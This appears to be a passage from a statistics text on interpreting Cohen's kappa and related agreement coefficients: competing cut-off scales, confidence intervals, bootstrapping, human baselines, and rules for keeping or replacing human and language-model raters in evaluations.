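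Joseph Fleiss's 1981 textbook divides kappa values into three bands: poor below 0.40, fair to good from 0.40 to 0.75, and excellent above 0.75. Banerjee and colleagues repeat these bands but say they hold "for most purposes" and add "or so" after each number. Most users leave out both qualifications. *Wonders of Biostatistics* (2012) credits Fleiss's cut-offs to Landis and Koch, but their scale shares only the 0.40 boundary, which separates fair from moderate. On their scale, 0.75 falls inside the "substantial" band.

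Krippendorff's cut-offs are for alpha, and they are stricter. He advises researchers to rely on ratings with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. Unlike the others, he gave a reason, which was that correlations between hand-coded variables tend not to reach statistical significance when reliability is below 0.80.

That reason is sound, but it doesn't justify one fixed cut-off. Suppose two variables have a true correlation of 0.50. Random rating errors shrink the observed correlation to 0.40 if both variables have a reliability of 0.80, and to 0.33 if both reliabilities are 0.667. With 25 items, only the 0.40 correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, but with 40 items both are.

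McHugh proposed a stricter scale for kappa: none (up to 0.20), minimal (0.21 to 0.39), weak (0.40 to 0.59), moderate (0.60 to 0.79), strong (0.80 to 0.90) and almost perfect (above 0.90). *Evaluating inter-rater reliability in the context of "Sysmex UN2000 detection of protein/creatinine ratio…"*, a commentary on a kidney-disease screening study, summarises the argument: calling 61% agreement "substantial" would be misleading in a clinical laboratory, where a 40% error rate would be serious.

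The 40% figure comes from reading kappa as raw agreement. If pass and fail are equally common, raters with a kappa of 0.61 agree on about 80% of items. If the raters are also equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each is wrong about 11% of the time. The 40% figure therefore doesn't show that laboratories need McHugh's standard, though they may well need a higher one than other users.

The table shows how the scales label the same values. Altman's scale, from a 1991 textbook, is a slightly modified version of Landis and Koch's.

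| Value | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss | McHugh | Krippendorff (for alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.35** | fair | fair | poor | minimal | discard |
| **0.52** | moderate | moderate | fair to good | weak | discard |
| **0.65** | substantial | good | fair to good | moderate | discard |
| **0.78** | substantial | good | excellent | moderate | tentative |
| **0.85** | almost perfect | very good | excellent | strong | rely on it |

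A kappa of 0.65 can therefore be substantial, moderate or unusable, depending on whose cut-offs are used. Even the word "fair" is ambiguous, since a kappa that is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale is "poor" on Fleiss's. According to El Emam, Altman wrote that any kappa much below 0.5 indicates poor agreement, although his own scale labels 0.45 "moderate".

Some researchers deal with this by reporting two labels. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, which tested how consistently people classify blood-flow traces, interprets its kappas on both Landis and Koch's scale and McHugh's. This discloses the problem but doesn't help readers who don't know which scale suits the task.

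### Three objections to fixed lines

The 0.40 and 0.75 cut-offs are not based on evidence about outcomes, such as a finding that decisions based on ratings with a kappa of 0.35 turn out worse than those based on ratings with a kappa of 0.45, by enough to matter. El Emam notes that there is no clear general basis, such as an economic one, for setting such a threshold.

Kappa also changes with choices unrelated to how good the raters are. In Landis and Koch's own example, the neurologists' unweighted kappa for the 149 patients from Winnipeg was 0.208, which falls in the gap between "slight" and "fair". When Landis and Koch counted neighbouring diagnoses as agreement, kappa rose to 0.596, at the top of "moderate". For the 69 patients from New Orleans, the same change raised kappa from 0.297 ("fair") to 0.789 ("substantial").

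The weights for partial credit have a similar effect. Kappa for the three-point table in the section on weighted kappa was 0.52, 0.60 or 0.69 depending on the weights, enough to change the Landis and Koch label. El Emam points out that Fleiss gave essentially the same bands for weighted and unweighted kappa, so a researcher can improve the label just by adding weights. The number of categories and the prevalence of the fault being checked for also affect kappa. As the fault becomes rarer, kappa for the two raters who are each right 90% of the time falls from 0.64 to 0.25, and the label changes from "fair to good" to "poor".

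The most important objection to these cut-offs is that how much agreement you need depends on what the ratings are for. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a textbook extract, makes this point but still gives two of the standard scales. It adds that kappa is hard to interpret in terms of the precision of a single observation.

A small calculation helps with that difficulty. If two raters report a fault equally often, then:

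chance that the second rater confirms a report = kappa + (1 − kappa) × share of items reported

Suppose two raters each report a fault in 5% of answers. The second rater confirms 43% of the first rater's reports if kappa is 0.40, and 76% if it is 0.75. If a report only sends the answer to a person for review, 43% may be acceptable. If it automatically suspends a user's account, even an "excellent" kappa of 0.75 means a second rater would have cleared about one in four suspended users.

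Low agreement does less harm when the goal is an average over many items. Two raters who each judge pass or fail correctly 80% of the time have a kappa of about 0.36 on evenly split items, which is poor on Fleiss's scale. Suppose one of them rates 2,000 answers from each of two chatbots whose true pass rates are 60% and 50%. The rater's mistakes shrink the expected difference from 10 percentage points to 6, but that is still nearly four standard errors, so the better chatbot will almost certainly score higher. This assumes the rater is equally accurate on both chatbots. Rating more answers would not remove a bias towards one of them.

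### The case for a line fixed in advance

An arbitrary line can still be useful if researchers choose it before they see the result. Otherwise, a team that gets 0.45 can argue that its task was unusually subjective, and a team that gets 0.65 can pick a scale on which that counts as "substantial". Fixing the line in advance, along with the coefficient, the weights and the items, removes most of this freedom. *ValueBlindBench*, described earlier, fixed its lines this way.

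Readers need to be convinced that a cut-off was chosen before the results were known, as a dispute in American psychiatry shows. In January 2012, the team running the field trials for DSM-5, the fifth edition of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, published its standard for the trials, which treated a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 as a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 as acceptable. Psychiatric News reported that the team was still analysing the results at the time. A response in Psychiatric Times called the standard "a drastic lowering of the bar" and said that accepting such values would take psychiatry back more than 30 years.

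The team had a reasonable argument for its standard, because a low kappa may be the best anyone can do with a rare disorder and a single interview. At a prevalence of 5% and a kappa of 0.2, a second clinician would diagnose the disorder in 24% of the patients the first clinician diagnosed with it and in 4% of the others, so the first diagnosis is still informative. But the team published the standard after collecting the data, and outsiders had to trust that the results had not influenced it. Publishing the same cut-offs before the trials began would have answered this part of the complaint.

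Fixing a cut-off in advance stops the result from influencing it but doesn't make it the right cut-off, so the plan should also say why the ratings need that level of agreement, perhaps with a calculation like the one for confirmed reports. On evenly split pass/fail items, two equally accurate raters with independent errors reach a kappa of 0.40 when each is right 82% of the time, and 0.75 when each is right 93% of the time. Many teams will find it easier to say what accuracy they need than what kappa they need.

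### Sampling error

A kappa computed from 100 answers is an estimate of what the same raters would get on a much larger set of similar answers. With few answers, the estimate can be far off. In the field trials for DSM-III, an earlier edition of the manual, four diagnoses had a perfect kappa of 1.00, each based on three or fewer cases.

The simplest formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of this sampling error, is:

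standard error ≈ √(Po(1 − Po) / (n(1 − Pe)²))

Here n is the number of items. The formula divides the ordinary standard error of a percentage, √(Po(1 − Po) / n), by 1 − Pe to put it on kappa's scale. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below kappa to 1.96 above.

The three-point table has a Po of 0.68, a Pe of 0.338 and 100 items. Its standard error is √(0.2176 / 43.82) = 0.070, and the interval around its kappa of 0.52 runs from 0.38 to 0.65, so the true kappa could be below or above 0.40. With 400 items and the same proportions, the standard error halves and the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.59, entirely above 0.40. About 145 items would have been just enough to keep the whole interval above that cut-off.

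The simple formula treats Pe as a known quantity, but Pe also comes from the sample. Fleiss and colleagues corrected this in 1969. Their formula looks complicated, but you can compute it by giving every item a value v. If the first rater puts an item in category i and the second puts it in category j, then:

v = (1 − Pe, if i and j are the same; otherwise 0) − (1 − Po) × (second rater's share of i + first rater's share of j)

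standard error = standard deviation of v / ((1 − Pe)² × √n)

In their example of 200 cases with a kappa of 0.43, the correct standard error is 0.054, while the simple formula gives 0.062. They concluded from many such examples that the older formulas overestimate the error, but for the three-point table the simple formula gives 0.070, slightly less than the correct value of 0.071. The two formulas differ more when ratings are skewed, and statistical software generally uses the correct one.

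Skewed ratings also need many more items. The next table applies the 1969 formula to the three-point table and to the two pairs with 90% agreement from the section on skewed ratings.

| Ratings | Kappa | 95% interval with 100 items | Items needed for ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1 (evenly split)** | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.92 | about 140 |
| **Three-point table** | 0.52 | 0.38 to 0.66 | about 190 |
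| **Pair 2 (90% passes)** | 0.44 | 0.16 to 0.73 | about 830 |

Pair 2's interval overlaps four of Landis and Koch's bands, from slight to substantial. Few of its 100 answers are failures, and those few largely determine kappa. A plan to rate 100 items may therefore be adequate for one criterion in a rubric and nearly useless for another.

Some researchers with small samples do not compute kappa at all. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan* rated six provinces and territories on six criteria, which gave 36 ratings, and reports no kappa because it would be "more likely to mislead than to inform". The concern is justified. With a Po of 0.80 and a Pe of 0.50, 36 items would give a kappa of 0.60 and an interval from 0.34 to 0.86, which runs from poor to excellent on Fleiss's scale. But without any measure of agreement, readers cannot tell whether the raters agreed on most cells or on half of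 them. A table of the original ratings, with a kappa and its interval, would have avoided both problems.

Banerjee and colleagues say that testing whether kappa differs from zero is of little interest when raters are trained, because trained raters nearly always agree more than they would by chance. The lower end of kappa's confidence interval is more useful. If a plan requires a kappa of at least 0.40, the cautious approach is to require the lower end to be above 0.40, which also gives the team a reason to rate enough items.

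### Bootstrapping the items

The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. You draw 100 answers at random from the original 100, keeping each answer's ratings attached and putting each answer back before drawing the next. Some answers will appear two or three times and others not at all. You then recompute Po, Pe and kappa for the new list. After doing this a few thousand times, you sort the kappas and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%, and the range that remains is the interval.

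The same procedure works for weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or the average over all pairs in a group, for which formulas are awkward or need very large samples. It also works for the difference between two kappas on the same answers, as long as each draw recomputes both. If the answers come in clusters, such as ten answers to each prompt, each draw should sample whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similarly easy or hard.

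The bootstrap can only reuse what is in the sample, which causes trouble when one category is rare. The two veterinary examiners in the previous section both ruled out only one of the 60 left eyes. About 36% of bootstrap samples would leave that eye out, and kappa would be zero or negative in all of them. The resulting interval would be wide, which is appropriate, but its exact limits would depend on a single dog.

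The failure is worse when two raters agree on every item. Both formulas then give a standard error of 0, and every bootstrap sample gives a kappa of 1 or an undefined value, so the interval is 1.00 to 1.00 even with three items. The "rule of three" is a rough remedy. If an event never occurs in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 / n. Two raters who agree on 30 pass/fail items, split evenly between pass and fail, could therefore still disagree on about 10% of items in the long run, which would give a kappa of about 0.80.

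These intervals account for the sampling of items but not the choice of raters. A study with three experts and 2,000 answers can therefore have a very narrow interval and still give a poor idea of how much experts in general agree.

### Gwet's method for choosing a band

Gwet addresses sampling error by keeping the published scales but changing how researchers apply them. The AgreeStat chapter notes that a coefficient of 0.50, which would normally count as moderate, is not statistically significant when two raters sort ten items into two categories. Two people who rated ten answers by tossing coins would match on eight or more about 5% of the time, and their kappa would then usually be about 0.6. In the chapter's simulations, purely random ratings were sometimes labelled "excellent" when a scale was read in the usual way.

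Gwet's method represents the true coefficient by a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with the standard error as its standard deviation, and then truncates it at −1 and 1. Starting from the best band, it adds up the probabilities that the true value lies in each band until the total exceeds 95%. The last band added is the label.

CRAN's *irrCAC-benchmarking*, a guide to Gwet's software for the statistics language R, gives an example with a coefficient of 0.775 and a standard error of 0.143. On Landis and Koch's scale, the probability is 40% that agreement is "almost perfect", 88% that it is "substantial" or better, and 99.5% that it is "moderate" or better. The label is therefore "moderate", although 0.775 lies in the "substantial" band. On Fleiss's scale, the label drops from "excellent" to the middle band. The coefficient here is AC1, for which the kappa labels are doubtful, but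 the steps are the same for kappa.

In effect, the method reads the label about 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. A larger study can therefore get a higher label for the same kappa, but the cut-offs are still arbitrary, and the method adds another arbitrary threshold at 95%. The three-point table falls almost exactly on that threshold. With the 1969 standard error, the probability that the true kappa exceeds 0.40 is 94.97%, so agreement is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Fleiss's. With the simple standard error, the probability is 95.1%, and agreement is "moderate" and "fair to good" respectively. The difference between these probabilities is too small to matter, which is a good reason to publish the interval as well as the label, or instead of it.

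Gwet considers the choice of scale less important than how researchers use it, but makes an exception for Fleiss's. An earlier edition of the AgreeStat chapter calls that scale bad because its middle band is so wide and puts "intermediate" together with "good". The criticism of the wording is fair, but the width suits the precision of most studies, since finer bands are useful only when there are enough items to tell them apart. With 100 items, the interval for the three-point table is 0.28 wide, which is too wide to fit inside any of Landis and Koch's bands, most of which are 0.20 wide.

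### Cut-offs drawn from what a field achieves

El Emam replaced the general cut-offs with ones from a particular field, software process assessment, in which assessors rate how well an organisation carries out tasks such as specifying a system's requirements. Pairs of assessors, or three assessors in one study, attended the same interviews, read the same documents and then independently rated each practice on a four-point scale from "not adequate" to "fully adequate".

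The data came from 19 projects in seven European organisations and included 75 processes, each with its own kappa. El Emam dropped four processes because all their ratings fell in one cell, which leaves kappa undefined, and a fifth because one assessor was extremely biased. The quartiles of the remaining 70 kappas became the cut-offs:

| Kappa | Label | Position among the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.45** | poor | bottom quarter |
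| **0.45 to 0.62** | moderate | second quarter |
| **0.63 to 0.78** | substantial | third quarter |
| **Above 0.78** | excellent | top quarter |

The outer quartiles are close to Fleiss's cut-offs of 0.40 and 0.75, as El Emam remarks. This is weak support for the cut-offs, because a different field, rating scale or set of weights could easily have given different quartiles. Each kappa also covered only one process, so some of the spread between kappas is sampling error. With more ratings per process, the quartiles would probably have been closer together.

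Educational testers call this kind of scale norm-referenced because it compares a result with other results, whereas a criterion-referenced scale compares it with what a decision requires. El Emam chose a norm-referenced scale because the data existed for it, and acknowledges that the paper does not address how reliability affects the decisions people make with the scores. Because such a scale always puts about a quarter of its reference group in the top band, it would rate the best quarter "excellent" even if every assessor in the field did poor work.

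The nearest thing to a reference group for model raters is a set of ten medical studies that Li and colleagues compared in a review. Each reported Cohen's kappa between a model and human experts. The values ran from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. A kappa of 0.76 would be slightly below that median, although it counts as excellent on Fleiss's scale.

Li and colleagues say that the range covers "moderate" to "strong" agreement "under conventional benchmarks", without naming the benchmarks. No single scale in the table above gives those labels to both ends of the range. Landis and Koch would call 0.59 moderate and 0.88 almost perfect, while McHugh would call them weak and strong. The review also describes a kappa of 0.67, from a model that graded clinical risk in four classes, as moderate. That is McHugh's label, and Landis and Koch would call it substantial. A paper should name the scale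 it uses, because it is easy to mix scales without readers noticing.

The range also makes agreement look better than it was in some of the studies. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts, which is outside the range the review gives for the ten studies. GPT-4o reached 0.88 on the quality of medical images and did worse on mental health prompts. Because agreement differs so much between tasks, the ten values are a poor norm for any single task. The ten studies are also a small share of the 134 in the review, and researchers whose model agreed poorly with experts may have been less likely to publish a kappa.

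The review attributes the gap between a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 to a dominant rating category. But those figures imply a chance agreement of 0.51. If the ratings were pass/fail, the two categories must have been nearly balanced, and the gap is the ordinary correction for chance.

### The human–human baseline as a yardstick

It is usually better to compare a model's agreement with the human raters to the human raters' agreement with each other on the same items. Both figures then share the same items, categories, weights and prevalence, so most of the factors that make kappa hard to compare between studies affect them similarly. El Emam's norm, by contrast, comes from other projects, and Gwet's method still uses general cut-offs.

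In *EUDAIMONIA*, for example, kappa was 0.71 between the model and the people and 0.76 among the people. On Fleiss's scale, only the second value is excellent, because the cut-off is 0.75. Using the agreement among people as a baseline makes the model's value easier to interpret, since it shows that the model agrees with people nearly as well as they agree with each other. A later section covers tests for whether the 0.05 difference is real.

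The baseline has to come from individual people doing the job under the same conditions as the model. Their agreement will be too high for a fair comparison if they discussed the items first, and too low if they were hurried or untrained. The baseline is also only a relative standard. A model with a kappa of 0.85 against experts who agree with each other at 0.95 falls short of it, but may still be more than good enough for picking out answers that need a closer look.

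This standard doesn't work when the human raters agree poorly with each other. The next table shows the kappa between a model and one human rater, assuming that the items are evenly split between pass and fail and that raters make mistakes independently.

| Model's accuracy | Kappa if humans are right 95% of the time | Kappa if humans are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **50% (guessing)** | 0 | 0 |
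| **70%** | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| **90%** | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| **100%** | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| **Human–human baseline** | 0.81 | 0.16 |

When the humans are accurate, the values are far apart and the baseline is hard to reach. But if the humans are right only 70% of the time, a model that is also right 70% of the time meets the baseline exactly. With 100 items, a kappa of 0.16 has a 95% interval of about ±0.19, which includes zero, so the study could not rule out that the model was guessing.

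A fixed cut-off can also be too strict, as it is here. These human raters make enough errors that even a model that made none would have a kappa of only 0.40 with them, so a team that required 0.75 would reject it.

The evaluation of AI for drug discovery described earlier had this problem on three of its four criteria, because its experts agreed reasonably well only on completeness. Matching the experts would have shown something useful about a model on completeness, but very little on the other three criteria. A model that beat the experts on those three might only have been more consistent than they were.

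A cut-off like 0.40 is therefore most useful as a minimum that the human–human kappa should meet before the team uses it to judge a model. If the items are reasonably balanced and the interval for that kappa extends below 0.40, the team has reason to stop and look at the disagreements. If the raters read the rubric differently, the team can rewrite it and have them rate a fresh set of items. If they made careless mistakes, training or more raters per item will help. If they understood the rubric and still disagree, the criterion may depend on taste or values, and there may be no single correct rating for the model to match.

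## Deciding which raters to keep

When agreement in an evaluation group is poor, dropping the rater who agrees least with the others will almost always raise the group's kappa, whether or not it improves the ratings.

Suppose that three people (H1, H2 and H3) and two models (M1 and M2) mark the same answers pass or fail, with these kappas:

| | H2 | H3 | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H1** | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
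| **H2** | | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| **H3** | | | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| **M1** | | | | 0.82 |

The mean kappa over all ten pairs is 0.52. The team keeps only raters whose mean kappa with the other four is at least 0.40.

| Rater | Mean kappa with all other raters | Mean kappa with other people only | Group average without this rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H1** | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| **H2** | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
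| **H3** | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| **M1** | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| **M2** | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

H3 misses the cut-off. Removing H3 raises the group average from 0.52 to 0.62, but only because the average no longer includes H3's four kappas, which were the lowest in the table.

The models have the highest mean agreement with all other raters, partly because each model's mean includes the 0.82 between the two models. If the means include only agreement with human raters, M2 drops below H1 and H2, and M1's lead over H1 shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01. Even that lead comes from an uneven comparison, because H3 is one of three raters in M1's mean but one of two in H1's. When both are compared only with H2 and H3, H1 averages 0.50 and M1 0.48.

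Two accurate models should agree with each other to some extent, and the table shows roughly how much. If raters make independent mistakes and pass similar shares of the answers, the kappa between any two of them is about the product of their kappas with the correct answers. The kappa between M1 and M2 should then be about:

(H1–M1 kappa × H2–M2 kappa) / H1–H2 kappa = 0.58 × 0.57 / 0.62 = 0.53

The accuracy of H1 and H2 cancels out of this formula. The actual kappa is 0.29 higher than the formula predicts, which suggests that the models share habits or mistakes. A later section covers this problem.

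Real groups can agree less than this one. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), seven people and models labelled the same 90 items. Kappa was about 0.6 between models but only 0.17 between people. One annotator had a kappa of at most 0.17 with every other rater, and an expert's highest kappas were around 0.26. A 0.40 rule would have dropped both people.

### What a low kappa can mean

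H3's kappas could have different causes. Suppose that H1 passes 65 of 100 answers and H3 passes 30, all among H1's 65. They disagree on 35 answers and their kappa is 0.38, as in the table. In this case, H3 applies a higher pass mark than H1 but has made no random mistakes.

Alternatively, all three people may have the same pass mark, and H3 may make more mistakes. If the answers are evenly split and mistakes are independent, H1 and H2 would each be right about 89% of the time and H3 about 74%.

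Even in this second case, dropping H3 could make the final verdicts less accurate, although it raises the average human kappa from 0.45 to 0.62. The majority verdict of all three people would be right 94% of the time. H1 and H2 alone, with a coin toss to settle their disagreements, would be right 89% of the time.

A rater may also have read unclear instructions in a different but reasonable way. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners score the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions from 0 to 10. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for all three, 0.76 without Examiner A and 0.22 without Examiner B. They also computed alpha for every panel of three drawn from the examiners and three models. It was at most 0.49 for the ten panels that included A and at least 0.63 for the ten that did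 not.

Most of the disagreement came from three answers that reached the correct conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case. A gave them 1, 1 and 2, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. On the other 12 answers, alpha for the three examiners was 0.73. The official grading rules do not specify how serious such an omission is. Almost any retention rule would drop A, but it is better to add a sentence to the grading rules that settles this. Dropping A would hide the gap in the rules and discard a legitimate reading of them.

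### The order of work

Kappa cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a team should look at the answers themselves before it drops anyone. A sensible order is:

1. Each rater scores the items alone, without seeing other ratings or knowing which system wrote each answer.
2. The team computes the table of pairs and compares the raters' distributions, which shows whether strictness could explain a low kappa.
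3. Someone reads the items on which raters disagree, preferably without knowing who gave which rating.
4. The team rewrites unclear instructions, retrains people who misunderstood them and corrects the models' prompts.
5. The raters score a new batch, and the team applies a retention rule that it wrote down before it saw any ratings.
6. The remaining raters score fresh items, and the team reports their agreement on those.

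Raters have to score independently before they discuss their ratings, because discussion removes the evidence of disagreement. In *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials*, three specialists initially disagreed on 14 of 192 item scores and agreed on all of them after discussion. The study correctly calculated its reliability statistics from the initial scores. It is also best to decide beforehand how to settle disagreements. *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* planned for two raters to discuss one-point differences and for a third rater to settle larger ones.

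Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) give a good example of the repair step in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*. They wrote seven yes/no criteria for chatbot responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, such as whether a response validates a delusion. They tested the criteria on three prompts and redefined those with poor agreement. Two people then independently rated the responses to 16 other prompts, and their kappa was 0.80 over 448 judgments. Including the three test prompts in that kappa would have mixed ratings made under the old and new definitions.

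A team can also test raters before the main work. *Judge's Verdict* trained its human raters on examples with known answers, then required at least 80% accuracy on a pilot of 350 tasks. A test like this measures whether a rater can do the job, while agreement with other raters is evidence of that only if those raters can do the job themselves.

The written rule should specify the coefficient, which partners count, the cut-off, the number of items, and whether someone will replace a dropped rater. With 100 evenly split answers, a kappa of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.09, so H3's mean of 0.36 is not clearly below the 0.40 cut-off.

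### Comparing the rules

**Mean kappa with the others.** This rule keeps raters whose average kappa with the other raters is above a cut-off. It is easy to apply and works best with many interchangeable raters, some of whom may be careless. *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements* used a version of it for ratings of small patches of images. It computed alpha for every pair of people who had rated the same patches, kept the 122 people whose average was above 0.40 and dropped 18. The researchers chose the cut-off after looking at a histogram of the averages, so it depended on the ratings.

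In a group of people and models, a rater's mean kappa should include only their kappas with people. Suppose a person has a kappa of 0.50 with each of two other people and 0.25 with each of two models. The person's mean is 0.50 with the people and 0.375 with all four raters, so if the models were included, a rule that drops raters with a mean below 0.40 would drop this person for disagreeing with the models.

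The **kappa with a consensus** rule compares each rater with the majority or median of the others. The consensus must exclude the rater's own vote, which would inflate the kappa. For example, suppose the correct answers are evenly split between yes and no, two people are each right 80% of the time, and a third rater tosses a coin. The coin-tosser matches the majority of all three 66% of the time, for a kappa of 0.32, because the coin decides the majority whenever the other two disagree. The coin-tosser's kappa with a consensus of only the other two would be 0.

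A consensus is less noisy than an individual rater, but it doesn't show whose votes produced it. In the five-rater group, each person is compared with the consensus of the other four raters, and half of those votes come from the two models. Using only the other two people's votes avoids this, but two votes often tie.

**Leave-one-out change.** This rule recomputes the group's agreement without each rater in turn. It sounds like an independent check on the mean-kappa rule, but with average pairwise kappa the two contain the same information. For a group of R raters:

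change in group average = 2 × (group average − rater's mean kappa) / (R − 2)

For H3, this is 2 × (0.516 − 0.355) / 3 = 0.107. Removing any rater whose mean is below the group average therefore raises the average. Unless all the means are equal, at least one rater will be below the average, however good the group is.

Repeatedly dropping the lowest rater eventually removes every person from this group. The group average is 0.62 after dropping H3, 0.66 after also dropping H1, and 0.82 after also dropping H2, which leaves only two models. Leave-one-out is useful for finding a rater whose scores need a closer look, but a higher average without that rater is not a reason to drop them.

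**Distance from the human–human baseline.** We can also decide whether to keep a model by comparing its average agreement with people to the human–human baseline from the previous section. This rule gives models no credit for agreeing with one another, but the result depends on which people are in the group. With H3 included, M1's average with people is 0.51, above the baseline of 0.45. Without H3, M1's average rises to 0.59 but the baseline rises to 0.62, so M1 falls below it.

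### How much should people vary?

*Judge's Verdict* turns the last rule into a score that allows for differences between the human pairs. Three people marked each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.801. For each of 54 models, the paper averaged the model's kappas with the three people and defined:

z = (model's average kappa − average of the human pairs) / standard deviation of the human pairs

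A model with a z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". Of the 36 models that passed an earlier test based on correlation, 23 were human-like, 4 were super-consistent and 9 had a z below −1.

The standard deviation is the weak point because it comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of people. Even if the kappas were independent, a 95% interval for their true spread would run from about half the estimate to six times it, and they aren't independent, because each person belongs to two of the pairs. The formula also divides by three, whereas the usual sample formula divides by two. Dividing by two would reduce every z by 18% and move one of the four super-consistent models into the human-like group.

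One unusual person can also make the test much easier to pass. In the five-rater example, the kappas of the three human pairs have a standard deviation of 0.12, mostly because of H3. A model with a kappa of 0.35 with every person would have a z of −0.87 and count as human-like. If the three human kappas were almost identical, the test would reject nearly every model.

The published scores do not match the formula. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, below the baseline of 0.801, but its z is positive, at 0.61. The human average and standard deviation should be the same for every model, so a higher kappa should always give a higher z. But GPT-4.5 has a higher kappa than Bagel 34B (0.806 versus 0.804) and a lower z (0.90 versus 1.01). The paper describes the human average as depending on which model is in the group, so the scores probably come from a different calculation.

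The name "super-consistent" also exaggerates the difference from people. The four models' kappas range from 0.804 to 0.813, barely above the 0.801 between people. If people's mistakes were independent, a rater who made none would have a kappa of about 0.9 with each person. The paper suggests that super-consistent models might be more reliable than individuals or ignoring subtleties, but the differences are too small to need either explanation.

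The choice of cut-off matters more. Widening the range of z that counts as human-like from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between −1.96 and 1.96 raises the number of accepted models, including super-consistent ones, from 18 to 33.

Any rule based on the human baseline becomes too lenient when human raters hardly agree. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a formal test for replacing human raters, found that a model giving random ratings could pass when human agreement was below 0.1. It recommends using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

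### Swapping a model into a person's seat

Another approach is to replace one person with a model and see how the group's agreement changes. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DeepSurvey* with experts who chose the better of two literature surveys or called a tie.

| Group | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| **All people** | 0.658 |
| **One person replaced by a model** | 0.640 |
| **One person replaced by random ratings** | 0.246 |

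The model lowered the group's kappa by only 0.018. The pairwise gap was larger, with kappa averaging 0.646 between the model and people and 0.696 between people.

Group kappas tend to understate differences between raters because replacing one rater leaves the pairs among the others unchanged. The replacement affects two of the three pairs in a group of three, but only 9 of the 45 in a group of ten, where even a random rater would lower a group kappa of 0.66 only to about 0.53. Pairwise kappas are therefore better evidence, especially in large groups. Random ratings are also a very low standard to beat. Yang and colleagues included a more demanding comparison, in which another person replaces the removed rater.

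*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) uses such swaps to decide whether a model can replace a person in scoring student answers. The replacement is acceptable if the group's alpha does not fall. In the five-rater example, the average kappa of the three people is 0.45. It rises to 0.60 if M1 replaces H3, but falls to 0.44 if M1 replaces either H1 or H2. The average over the three swaps is 0.49, so M1 appears to preserve agreement, but only because of the gain from replacing H3. The next section covers formal tests of replacement.

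### Do low-agreement raters harm the group?

Two studies from 2026 draw opposite lessons from low agreement. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, argue that adding raters who agree poorly with the others can make a panel less reliable. They began with two models and added others in descending order of agreement. The reliability of the panel's average score fell from 0.70 with two models to 0.45 with three and 0.40 with four. These values are intraclass correlations, not kappas, and they follow the Spearman–Brown formula:

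reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between pairs. Solving for r gives 0.54 for the first two models, 0.21 for three and 0.14 for four. The third model's correlation with the first two was therefore only about 0.05 on average, and the fourth's with the other three was about 0.07. The third and fourth models added almost pure noise, so the case for dropping them is strong, but the same case would not apply to a moderately good rater. A third model would have kept reliability at 0.70 or higher if its correlation with the first two had averaged at least 0.39.

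The same formula corrects a comparison in *M-GATE* (2026), where three models and three people scored 300 items on a five-point scale. The models' average score correlated at 0.78 with the people's average. By the formula, the average of three such people should correlate at about 0.88 with the average of three others, so the models did not reach the human standard. *M-GATE* instead compares 0.78 with the people's pairwise correlation of 0.71 and describes it as at least as high as agreement among the people, but averages contain less noise than individual scores.

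In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) treat low agreement as a reason to keep a rater. Their benchmark contains questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Three models decide by majority vote whether each answer contains each required claim.

| Pair | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4** | 88.9% | 0.77 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4** | 86.0% | 0.72 |
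| **Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 78.0% | 0.58 |

Leaving out any one model produces ties on 11% to 22% of the claims. Shaik and colleagues conclude that the models are not redundant and all three should stay.

Their figures suggest instead that Claude and Gemini almost never disagreed about which claims were better supported, only about how much support a claim needed to pass. Claude passed 63.5% of the claims, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini passed 41.7%. Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22.0% of the claims, and their pass rates differ by 21.8 percentage points, so nearly every disagreement was a claim that Claude passed and Gemini failed. Their kappa was 0.58, which to two decimal places is the highest possible for two raters with these pass rates.

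GPT-5.4 was between them in strictness, so it almost always voted with the majority. When three raters give yes/no verdicts and disagree, exactly one is outvoted. The share of claims on which GPT-5.4 was that rater is:

(11.1% + 14.0% − 22.0%) / 2 = 1.6%

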